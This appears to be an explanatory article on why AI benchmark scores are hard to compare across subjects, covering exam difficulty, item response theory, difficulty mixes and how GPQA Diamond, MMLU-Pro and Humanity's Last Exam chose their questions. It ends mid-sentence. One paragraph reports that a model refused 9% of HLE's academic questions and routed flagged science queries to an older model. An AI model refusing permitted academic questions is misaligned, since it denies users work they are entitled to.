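# Comparing AI benchmark scores across subjects and normalising their difficulty

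## What does a score on an expert-level exam measure?

AI companies and outside organisations test models on exams of expert-level academic questions, called benchmarks, and publish the results as percentages. Each item in a benchmark is a question with an answer key, which is the answer that counts as correct. A model's accuracy is the percentage of items on which its answer agrees with the key. Benchmarks exist for physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, medicine and many other subjects, and readers often compare scores across them. But the scores also depend on how hard each exam is, how much a model can gain by guessing, and how many of the keys are wrong. A model that scores 96% in one subject and 57% in another may be stronger in the first, but the percentages alone don't show how much of the gap comes from these other factors.

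Each percentage is calculated from a table with one row per model and one column per item. *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI from the Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this table the response matrix. In the simplest case, a cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a model's accuracy is the average of its row. Two models can have the same accuracy but have solved quite different items.

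### Four exams and their top scores

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, describes them as PhD-level. Each question has four options, so random answering would earn about 25%, which is the exam's guessing floor. Artificial Analysis, a company that also tests models independently, reports on its results page *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with access to the web. The highest score on that page is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

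MMLU-Pro is far larger and broader, with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. Each question has ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. Codesota's web page *Humanity's Last Exam* puts the top models at about 91% on MMLU-Pro, but its scores for other exams are well out of date, so this figure is best read as a minimum.

Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors made the exam. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that models had passed 90% on older exams, which limited what those exams could show about the best models. According to Scale AI, 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice and 14% require the model to read a diagram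 or figure; most of the others ask for a short answer. The best model scored 8.3% at launch, and the top score had reached 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* is now 61.4%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

FrontierMath consists of 338 original problems in research-level mathematics, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones several days. The problems are not multiple choice. The model may run code as it works, and it submits a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number, so guessing almost never succeeds. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI's announcement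 *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 97.6% on Tier 4, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. On the leaderboard in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first with 100%, from a run that Epoch AI carried out in September 2026.

FrontierMath also shows how much a score depends on the answer key. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A flawed problem can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models correctly answered one public problem as written, but the problem contained a mistake. An exam with such problems has a score ceiling below 100%, so a model that scores 90% may have little left to get right.

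Evaluators call an exam saturated when the top models score so close together near the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond has reached that point. In OpenAI's announcement, six recent models score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven of the exam's 198 questions. With so few questions, chance has a considerable effect on scores. In Epoch AI's runs, a score in the mid-80s has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.6 points, and the usual formula for a proportion gives about 1.5 points for a score of 95%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods, now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the full HLE as legacy evaluations, and a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond has replaced HLE in the company's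 overall index.

### Four comparisons that readers draw

The table gives each model's best score at any effort setting, from a comparison that OpenAI published. The table predates Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. A dash means OpenAI gave no score.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPQA Diamond | HLE, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 96.0% | 57.2% |
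| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 94.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 93.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 92.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 95.3% | – |

Reading along a row compares one model on two subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on research mathematics and 57.2% on HLE, which covers a mixture of fields. The gap could mean that the model is much better at mathematics than across fields in general, that HLE's items are harder, or that more of HLE's answer keys are wrong. We can't tell which from these two scores alone. Similarly, Astra's 97.6% in mathematics and 96.0% in science don't show that it is about equally able in both, because those exams may also differ in difficulty or in the accuracy of their answer keys.

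A score listed under one model's name can include another model's answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has guardrails for sensitive queries in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a flagged question can go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this rerouting in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions from exams such as GPQA and HLE. The news article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions, and that its standing dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures. Few mathematics questions are likely to trigger these guardrails, so Fable 5's chemistry score may include more of Opus 4.8's answers than its mathematics score does.

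Comparing two models is harder when they were tested on different exams. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% on GPQA Diamond and has no FrontierMath score, while Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The 22-point gap between those scores means nothing by itself. These two models can still be compared because Opus 5 was also tested on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 1.6 points lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without a shared exam, the comparison would require a third model tested on both exams, or some other anchor, meaning something assumed to be the same on both.

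Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing rates of progress across subjects, because a point does not represent the same amount of progress in each. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 14.6 points and the score on GPQA Diamond by 1.4, but this does not show that mathematical ability grew ten times as fast as scientific ability. Sol had missed only about eleven of GPQA Diamond's questions, so no later model could have gained more than 5.4 points. Counting mistakes instead of points gives a smaller contrast, with wrong answers falling from about seven to one in mathematics and from about eleven to eight in science.

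On GPQA Diamond, the best AI model scores about 31 points above the human experts' 65%. On HLE, the best model in Artificial Analysis' runs scores nearly 30 points below human experts, whom Live Science puts at around 90% in their own fields. These gaps would show that AI has overtaken people in the natural sciences and trails them elsewhere only if the two groups of experts were equally good at their subjects, equally well matched to the questions, and equally motivated. If the GPQA experts were weaker relative to their field, part of the model's lead comes from the choice of experts.

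### Difficulty for whom?

All of these comparisons have the same problem, which is that an exam's difficulty depends on who takes it. The same 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are moderately hard for PhD experts, very hard for other skilled people and now easy for the leading models.

Which tasks are hard also differs between people and models. Staff at Epoch AI laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%, though they had already saturated GPQA. The staff had no proper human baseline, but their informal trials suggested that a person can do the task in well under half an hour. The furniture task would rank far below graduate chemistry on a difficulty scale based on human results, but above it on one based on the models' results.

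The same holds for difficulty within an exam. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* shows a response matrix for 19 models and 1,792 of HLE's items, sorted so that the easiest items, meaning those the 19 models most often got right, are on one side. Nineteen chemists would produce a different order, and nineteen later models might too. HLE's makers also chose the questions to defeat the models available at the time, which complicates the matter further.

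Item response theory (IRT) turns this relative notion of difficulty into a formula. It is a family of statistical models, developed for human examinations, that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest member is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here P(correct) is the chance that a given test-taker answers a given item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. Take a model with an ability of 1. On an item of difficulty 1 the two numbers cancel, and the chance of success is exactly 50%. On an easier item, of difficulty 0, it is 73%. On an item of difficulty 3 it falls to 12%. The curve approaches 0% and 100% at its ends and never reaches either. (It therefore has no guessing floor, which makes it a poor fit for weak models on a multiple-choice exam;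 richer versions add one.)

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every model's ability and every item's difficulty leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged. This makes it hard to compare subjects. Suppose a model correctly answers 73% of typical chemistry items and 50% of typical mathematics items. Its ability may be 1 in both subjects, with the mathematics items one unit harder, or the items may be equally difficult and its ability one unit lower in mathematics. Both explanations predict the same results, so further results from that model on those items could not distinguish them. Relating the two exams requires outside information. One attempt to supply it is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure.

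### Why 80% is not twice as good as 40%

The type of scale a number belongs to determines which comparisons are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Of the five models with a FrontierMath Tier 4 score in the table above, GPT-6 Astra ranks first, the two Claude Fable models share second place and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth, but the ranks alone don't show that the first gap is about twice the size of the next. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is set by convention. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Time is measured on a ratio scale. In a test of computer use, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75, so Astra took about half as long.

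Accuracy is confusing because it is a ratio scale of one thing, and people read it as a ratio scale of another. A model with 80% has given twice as many right answers as a model with 40%. That much is simple counting. (It has also given a third as many wrong answers, so even the counting offers a choice between "twice as good" and "three times as good".) Whether it has twice the ability is a different matter, and the Rasch curve makes it easy to check. Suppose that model A scores 80% and model B 40% on an exam whose items all have difficulty 0. Their abilities are then about 1.39 and −0.41. Now give the same two models an easier exam and a harder one:

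| Difficulty of every item | Model A | Model B | A's score divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4.2 |

Both models have the same ability in all three rows, but A is "twice as good" only on the middle exam. An examiner could produce any ratio of scores between 1 and 6 by making the questions easier or harder. The difference in ability stays at about 1.8 units, and it is legitimate to report that difference if the Rasch model holds. The ratio of the abilities is not meaningful because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and shifting the scale up by 5 would change the abilities to 6.39 and 4.59. The calculation also gives every question in an exam the same difficulty, which is not true of any real exam.

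## How does the mix of easy and hard questions change a score?

Real exams contain both easy and hard items. The share of items at each level of difficulty is the exam's difficulty mix, and a model's chance of success plotted against difficulty is its success curve. The model's score is its average chance of success across all the items, so levels with more items count for more.

Suppose a model follows the Rasch formula and has an ability of 1 in both chemistry and mathematics. In the chemistry exam, half of the questions have a difficulty of −1 and the other half have a difficulty of 1. The model answers 88% of the easier half and 50% of the harder half correctly, so it scores 69%. In the mathematics exam, half of the questions have a difficulty of 1 and the other half have a difficulty of 3. The model answers 50% and 12% of these correctly, so it scores 31%. The 38-point gap comes entirely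 from the mix of easy and hard questions, but a reader who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the model is much better at chemistry.

The average difficulty of each exam is not enough to correct for this, because the spread matters too. Both exams in the next table have an average difficulty of 1, but one has all its items at 1 and the other has half at −1 and half at 3.

| Model's ability | All items at 1 | Half at −1, half at 3 |
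|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% |

A model that improves from an ability of 0 to 2 gains 46 points on the first exam and 22 on the second. For this reason, the forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns against reading speed-ups or slowdowns into charts of scores over time. The choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If 60 of an exam's 300 problems depend on one skill, a model that acquires that skill gains 20 points at once.

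Neither exam in the table is simply better. Another post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, describes the choice facing someone writing 1,000 questions. Questions of roughly equal difficulty separate models very finely, but only models whose ability is close to that level. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range of ability, but there are fewer at each level, so the scores are noisier. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that designers choose questions deliberately, usually to span a range and to have answers a grader can check, rather than drawing them at random from all possible questions in a field. A chemistry exam's mix of easy and hard questions therefore reflects its makers' choices at least as much as chemistry itself.

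### When the mix reverses a ranking

The mix can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model X correctly answers 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while model Y correctly answers 85% of easy items and 50% of hard ones.

| Share of easy items | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 78% |
| 67% | 73% | 73% |
| 20% | 43% | 57% |

X leads whenever more than two thirds of the items are easy, and Y leads otherwise. This can happen only if the two success curves cross, with X above Y on easy items and below Y on hard ones.

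In the Rasch model the curves can't cross. The AI model with the higher ability is more likely to succeed on every item, so its expected score is higher on every exam. The mix changes only the size of its lead, as it did for models A and B in the previous section. The same holds for richer IRT models, as long as each test-taker has a single ability and the chance of success always rises with it. A reversal beyond what chance produces is therefore a sign that a single ability number isn't enough to describe each model. For example, X might be very reliable at routine work and Y better at finding an unusual approach.

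Some real models change places in a ranking when hard questions count for more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, ranked 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, using a method that gives extra credit for hard questions. A question's difficulty score rises when competent models fail it, and each model that answers it correctly earns that score divided by the number of models that did so. In effect, the method scores models on an exam with a much harder mix of questions. The new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking by accuracy, which means that about 33 of the 435 pairs of models changed places.

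In one of those pairs, Qwen2-0.5B had an accuracy of 20.2% and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite had 30.5%. Qwen ranked higher because it answered 5.5% of the hard questions correctly and DeepSeek only 2.4%. This is weak evidence that Qwen is better at anything. Well over half of the questions were multiple choice, and random guessing would get 10% to 25% of those right, so both models did worse on the hard questions than guessing alone would suggest. In a more persuasive pair, GPT-4o had the higher accuracy, but Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked above it after answering 5% more of the medium and hard questions correctly. Both are old models, and they were already close together, as were most of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues found had switched order.

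FrontierMath shows the effect within a single subject, because its makers sorted the problems by difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. On the old version of the benchmark, Epoch AI measured Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4. The post on the Y-axis problem compares Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, using rough figures. One model solved about 40% of the lower tiers and 20% of Tier 4, and the other about 60% and 5%. On all the private problems together, 86% of which came from the lower tiers, the second model would lead by 52% to 37%. On Tier 4 alone it would trail by 15 points. But Tier 4 had only 48 private problems at the time, so that gap comes from about ten solved problems against two or three, in a collection that turned out to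 contain many errors.

Claude Fable 5's FrontierMath score barely depends on the mix of tiers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it scores 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so any combination would give it almost the same result. However, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* confirmed from solve rates that the tiers did separate easier problems from harder ones for earlier models. People sorted the problems into tiers, and an exam whose mix looks demanding to them may be almost equally difficult throughout for a particular model.

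Exams mix topics as well as easy and hard questions. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures how evenly a model performs across the topics within each of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Where performance is uneven, adding questions on one topic shifts the average just as adding easy questions does.

### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, turn this averaging into a theory. They give each item a difficulty z between 0, the easiest, and 1, the hardest, and write s(z) for a model's chance of success at that difficulty. On a benchmark with n items, the score is

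score = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)) / n

Each of a benchmark's n items has a weight of 1/n at its own difficulty, so the benchmark is in effect a distribution over difficulty. The person reading the score may care about a different distribution, which the theory calls the target. A school choosing a homework tutor would want most of the weight on easy questions, and a research laboratory would want it on hard ones. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that the relevant distribution depends on the use.

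Sun and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a benchmark is from its target. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, calculated as the share of items moved multiplied by how far they move along the axis from 0 to 1. If the easy items in the example of models X and Y sit at 0.25 and the hard ones at 0.75, turning the exam with 80% easy items into the one with 20% means moving 60% of the items by 0.5, so the distance is 0.3.

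This distance limits how misleading a comparison of two models can be:

|gap on the benchmark − gap under the target| ≤ L × distance

L is the steepest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the difficulty axis. X leads by 10 points at 0.25 and Y leads by 20 points at 0.75, a shift of 30 points over half the axis. If the shift is steady, L is 60 points per unit, and the limit on the distortion is 60 × 0.3 = 18 points. The actual distortion is also 18 points, since X's lead of 4 turns into a lead of 14 for Y. If one model's lead under the target is larger than L × distance, the inequality guarantees that the benchmark ranks the two models in the same order. Y's lead of 14 points is less than 18, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the order reverses.

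This result is hard to use because L is unknown until someone has measured both models' success curves. Sun and colleagues publish distances for their benchmarks, but a distance alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular ranking is safe.

### Why choose an even spread as the target?

Often nobody has said which difficulties matter. For that case, Sun and colleagues propose a uniform target, which gives equal weight to every part of the difficulty axis, and they support it with a worst-case argument. Suppose one model leads another by an average of 10 points over the whole axis, but we don't know where the lead lies. It could be 20 points in the easier half and nothing in the harder half, or the reverse. A target with 80% of its weight on the easier half would show a lead of 16 points in the first case and 4 in the second, while the uniform target would show 10 in both. Sun and colleagues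 prove that the uniform target is the only one that never makes a lead look smaller than its true average, however the lead is spread along the axis.

The proof is sound, but it takes the difficulty axis as given. "Equal weight on every part" has a meaning only once someone has chosen a scale for difficulty. Items with Rasch difficulties of 0, 2 and 4 are evenly spaced on the Rasch scale, but a model of ability 0 fails them 50%, 88% and 98% of the time, so the last two are much closer together on a scale of failure rates. A mix that is uniform on one of these scales is uneven on the other, so the uniform target still reflects a preference, made through the choice of scale. Sun and colleagues offer the target as a default and don't claim that it is best for every purpose.

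### What 25 benchmarks look like

Sun and colleagues applied these measures to 25 benchmarks in seven domains, including mathematics, science, coding and medicine. They used existing results for the four that test agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. They ran 12 models on the other 21. The models ranged from SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters to Qwen3.5 with 397 billion, and each answered every science and medicine question four times. The researchers then estimated each item's difficulty with a Rasch model, adding an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice exams.

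The table gives the results for the exams closest to this subject. MedQA consists of questions from medical exams. The distance is from a uniform mix of difficulties. An exam with every item in the middle of the difficulty axis would have a distance of 0.25, and one with every item at one end would have a distance of 0.5.

| Exam | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
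|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 |
| MMLU-Pro Biology | 717 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.151 |
| MMLU-Pro Chemistry | 1,132 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 0.192 |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 1,299 | 0.121 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 | 0.178 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks, including all three MMLU-Pro subjects and MedQA, had a distance of 0.10 or more. GPQA Diamond's was below 0.10. If one model's lead over another shifted steadily by 30 points between the easiest and the hardest items, the mix could distort the comparison by at most 2.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on MedQA. That could change the order of models with close scores, but it matters little for models 20 points apart.

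The biology and physics exams may have different mixes even though their distances are similar, at 0.125 and 0.121, because the distance has no direction. Both exams may have too many easy items, or one may have too many easy items and the other too many hard ones. The distance between the two mixes could be anything from almost 0 to about 0.25.

The difficulty estimates also depend on the 12 models used to produce them. When Sun and colleagues left out one model at a time and estimated the difficulties again, the new values correlated with the old at 0.97 or higher on average for every benchmark. This suggests that no single model affects the estimates much, but it is little guide to what would happen if today's leading models replaced all 12, since nearly all of GPQA Diamond is easy for those models. Another study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), estimated difficulties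 on six datasets from the published results of thousands of models.

The study's main concern is that rankings could in theory reverse, but the Rasch model it uses to estimate difficulty rules this out. The 12 AI models' results did not fit the Rasch model exactly. Sun and colleagues found that the AI model with the higher overall score did worse on a single item in 25% of comparisons on GPQA Diamond and 26% on MedQA, against 4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 questions and no answer options. Guessing and the small number of attempts explain some of the difference. Scattered exceptions of this kind don't reverse a ranking unless they are concentrated at one end of the difficulty range.

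The last two columns of the table describe gaps, which are stretches of the difficulty axis where the exam has no items. If a model improves only at difficulties inside a gap, its score doesn't change. Sun and colleagues prove that the largest gap limits which improvements an exam can reliably detect. An improvement over a stretch narrower than that gap can fall entirely between two items, and then it won't show up however many times the exam is repeated. If the stretch is wider, it must include at least one item, so enough repetitions will reveal the improvement. On AIME 2024, the largest gap covers 18% of the axis, and the five largest together cover half.

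Sun and colleagues tested this by giving a model a little training to improve it near one of the difficulty gaps in AIME 2024. Its average on the original 30 questions rose by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from chance. With one question added in the gap, the same training raised the average by 2.4 points, which implies that success on the new question rose by about 72 points. Two similar trials on the 2025 and 2026 contests showed the same pattern. The trials show that a gap can hide an improvement, but not how often this matters, because the training targeted the gap. The same improvement could therefore raise a chemistry score but leave a physics score unchanged if only the physics exam has a gap at that difficulty.

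### Reweighting two exams to a common mix

If we know how difficult each item is, we can correct scores for the mix. Demographers use a similar method to compare death rates in a young country and an old one. They calculate the rate within each age group, then average those rates using the same weights for both countries. For exams, the groups are levels of difficulty.

Suppose 70% of the items on a chemistry exam are easy, and a model correctly answers 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones. It scores 75%. In physics it correctly answers 88% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones, but only 30% of the items are easy, so it scores 58%. If easy and hard items each get half the weight in both subjects, the scores become 65% in chemistry and 66.5% in physics, and the 17-point lead in chemistry disappears.

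Reweighting makes a score less precise. Suppose a chemistry exam has 200 items, 20 of them hard, and the success rates are the same as before, 90% on easy items and 40% on hard ones. The plain score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Giving the hard items half of the total weight raises it to about 5.6 points, because half of the score then depends on only 20 answers.

The exams must also overlap in difficulty. In the example at the start of this section, the chemistry items had difficulties of −1 and 1 and the mathematics items had difficulties of 1 and 3. They share only difficulty 1, where the AI model scores 50% in both subjects, and a comparison at that level correctly shows equal ability. Any common mix that includes items of difficulty 3 would need a chemistry result that nobody has collected. A statistical model can estimate that result, but the comparison then depends on its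 curve being right at a difficulty where there is no chemistry data.

Even with plenty of items at every level, the subject in which a model scores higher may depend on which common mix the analyst chooses. If a model answers 95% of easy and 30% of hard items in chemistry, and 85% and 50% in physics, its two success curves cross, as those of X and Y did. Its chemistry score is higher only if more than two thirds of the items in the mix are easy. Reporting the curves, or at least the success rate at each level, would give the reader more information than a single corrected score.

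Sun and colleagues tried a variant of reweighting that discards items. They marked evenly spaced points along the difficulty axis and kept only the nearest unused item to each point. They applied this to eight mathematics benchmarks and compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Discarding the same number of items at random raised it only to 0.895. About three fifths of the total gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and three of the eight didn't improve. The experiment supports balancing the mix when comparing models in mathematics, but it didn't test whether a balanced mathematics score is comparable with a balanced chemistry score.

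### Why 0.5 on one exam is not 0.5 on another

The obvious next step would be to take the published difficulties and reweight, say, MMLU-Pro Chemistry and MATH-500 to the same uniform mix. The numbers can't support this, because Sun and colleagues rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark:

z = (difficulty − lowest difficulty) / (highest difficulty − lowest difficulty)

Rescaling difficulties within each exam gives the easiest item 0 and the hardest 1, however easy or hard they are compared with items in other exams. Suppose that difficulties run from −3 to 1 in a chemistry exam and from −1 to 5 in a mathematics exam, on a scale common to both subjects. A rescaled difficulty of 0.5 then means −1 in chemistry and 2 in mathematics. A model with an ability of 1 in both subjects correctly answers 88% of chemistry items at that rescaled difficulty and 27% of mathematics items.

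Balancing each exam's mix of easy and hard questions does not make the scores comparable. If the questions in each exam are spread evenly between that exam's lowest and highest difficulties, both exams are at a distance of 0 from the uniform target. The model still scores 83% in chemistry and 35% in mathematics, even though its ability is the same in both.

The rescaling is also sensitive to single items. In an exam with difficulties from −2 to 2, an item of difficulty 0 is rescaled to 0.5. If an item of difficulty 6 is added, the same item moves to 0.25, and nearly every other item moves too. An error in the answer key could have this effect, because an item looks very hard when its key marks right answers wrong.

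The rescaling is not a problem for the study itself, which uses the scale to describe the spread of item difficulty within one benchmark at a time. But it removes the information needed to compare subjects, which is how much harder or easier the whole chemistry exam is than the whole mathematics exam.

The difficulties before rescaling cannot be compared across exams either, because the study fitted each exam separately and each fit has its own zero. The same 12 models took all 21 exams, so an analyst could join the scales by assuming that the models are, on average, equally able in chemistry and mathematics. Any difference in their results would then count as a difference in item difficulty. But if all 12 are better at chemistry, perhaps because their training data had more or better chemistry, the assumption would make the chemistry items look easier than they are, and a thirteenth model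 with the same advantage would appear to have none.

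## How does the way questions are chosen affect comparisons between subjects?

An exam's mix of difficulty depends heavily on the rule used to accept or reject questions. GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and HLE each selected questions from a larger pool. GPQA Diamond considered how people did on each question, MMLU-Pro considered how a panel of small models did, and HLE considered whether the best models of the time failed. Such a rule can filter one subject more heavily than another, which changes the gap between their scores.

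### GPQA Diamond keeps what experts can answer and outsiders can't

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote and checked GPQA's 448 questions, aiming for ones that a web search would not answer. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 that experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts missed. A chemistry question, for example, is included only if the chemists who check it reach the writer's answer and most of the people from other fields choose a different option.

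The experts' check removes many wrong keys. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), expert assessments put the objectivity of the full set at an estimated 74%, so specialists could perhaps dispute the answers to a quarter of its questions. The best model now agrees with Diamond's key on 96% of questions, which would be hard to explain if a quarter of those keys were doubtful. (The check also flatters the experts who did it, since Diamond consists of questions they got right, and this complicates the use of expert accuracy as a yardstick.)

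The outsiders' part of the rule is harder to interpret across subjects. Outsiders may be able to answer a biology question that depends on one obscure fact by searching the web for long enough, but not a physics question that needs a long calculation. If so, the rule would drop more of the ordinary biology questions than of the ordinary physics questions, and the remaining biology questions would be unusually hard. The rule doesn't lower any particular model's score, because no AI model was used to select the questions.

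### MMLU-Pro drops what a panel of small models could answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) started *MMLU-Pro* with 13,937 questions from MMLU, an older exam with four options per question, and merged its 57 subjects into 14. They gave the questions to eight small models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and dropped the 42% that more than four models answered correctly. They then added about 5,200 questions from a website of solved science problems and two existing collections, used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options, and had experts check the result.

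The screen removed 60% of the business questions, 57% of history, 50% of biology, 27% of chemistry and physics, and 16% of mathematics. Wang and colleagues take a high percentage as a sign that the questions were relatively simple, but questions that were simple for those eight models may not be simple for people. The pool of 1,063 mathematics questions is almost exactly the size of MMLU's five mathematics subjects combined, and the largest of the five, with 378 questions, is elementary mathematics. The screen removed only 172 mathematics questions, so more than 200 elementary ones must have survived, probably because the small models of the time were bad at calculating.

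This biases comparisons between subjects for every later model. Easy questions are removed only from subjects in which the panel was strong. A newer model that calculates reliably can answer the elementary mathematics questions that remain, while history has far fewer easy questions left. The model then scores higher in mathematics than in history partly because the panel was weak at mathematics.

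Wang and colleagues describe screening only the questions from MMLU, which make up all of history, law and health but only 16% of chemistry and 7% of engineering. Most chemistry and engineering questions therefore appear not to have been screened. Even the models used for screening still scored differently across subjects. Mistral-7B, one of the eight, got 49% in psychology and 24% in mathematics on the finished exam. A question could stay in if four of the eight models answered it correctly, and 38% of the psychology questions came from the website and weren't screened.

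### HLE keeps what the best models of 2024 failed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, accepted questions for review only if the most capable models of the day failed them. Scale AI lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 among those models. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Human experts then reviewed about 13,000 questions, and 3,000 of them made the first public release. The current exam has 2,500.

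This rule is much stricter than MMLU-Pro's, and it pushes the screening models' scores towards zero in every subject. Suppose one model screens 1,000 candidate questions in each of two subjects, and the organisers keep every question it misses on a single attempt.

| | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model always misses | 500 | 250 |
| Questions it gets right one time in five | 300 | 150 |
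| Questions it always gets right | 200 | 600 |
| Score on all candidates | 26% | 63% |
| Questions kept, on average | 740 | 370 |
| Score when it takes the finished exam | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The screen removes all the questions that the model always gets right, but only a fifth of those it sometimes gets right. When the same model takes the finished exam, it correctly answers a fifth of the remaining questions that it sometimes gets right, for a score of 48 out of 740 in chemistry and 24 out of 370 in mathematics. Phan and colleagues give the same explanation for why HLE's screening models scored above zero, and they caution against reading small movements near zero as progress.

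The model did far better on the candidate questions in mathematics than on those in chemistry, so its score of 6.5% in both subjects is not evidence that they are equally hard for it. The difference shows only in the rejected questions, 260 in chemistry and 630 in mathematics. Low scores in every subject were therefore to be expected at HLE's launch, however the subjects compared in difficulty for people or for models.

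Newer models can do well on HLE, but its questions in each subject are only those that the models of 2024 could not answer. Suppose those models failed the mathematics questions mostly because they reasoned too briefly, and the biology questions mostly because they lacked obscure facts. Longer reasoning would then raise the mathematics score much faster than the biology score, and a reader could easily wrongly conclude that newer models are generally better at mathematics than at biology.

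### Which subjects have more wrong answer keys?

Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps most of those with wrong answer keys. Suppose that chemistry and physics each have 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The screening models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions in chemistry and 40% in physics, and they never match a wrong key. Chemistry is left with 190 sound questions and 50 bad ones, so 21% of its keys are wrong. Physics is left with 570 sound questions and 50 bad ones, so 8% of its keys are wrong. The subject in which the models were stronger ends up with a larger share of wrong keys, unless human reviewers catch the errors afterwards.

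Error rates can differ widely even without such a screen. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of the whole exam is flawed, but the subjects are far apart:

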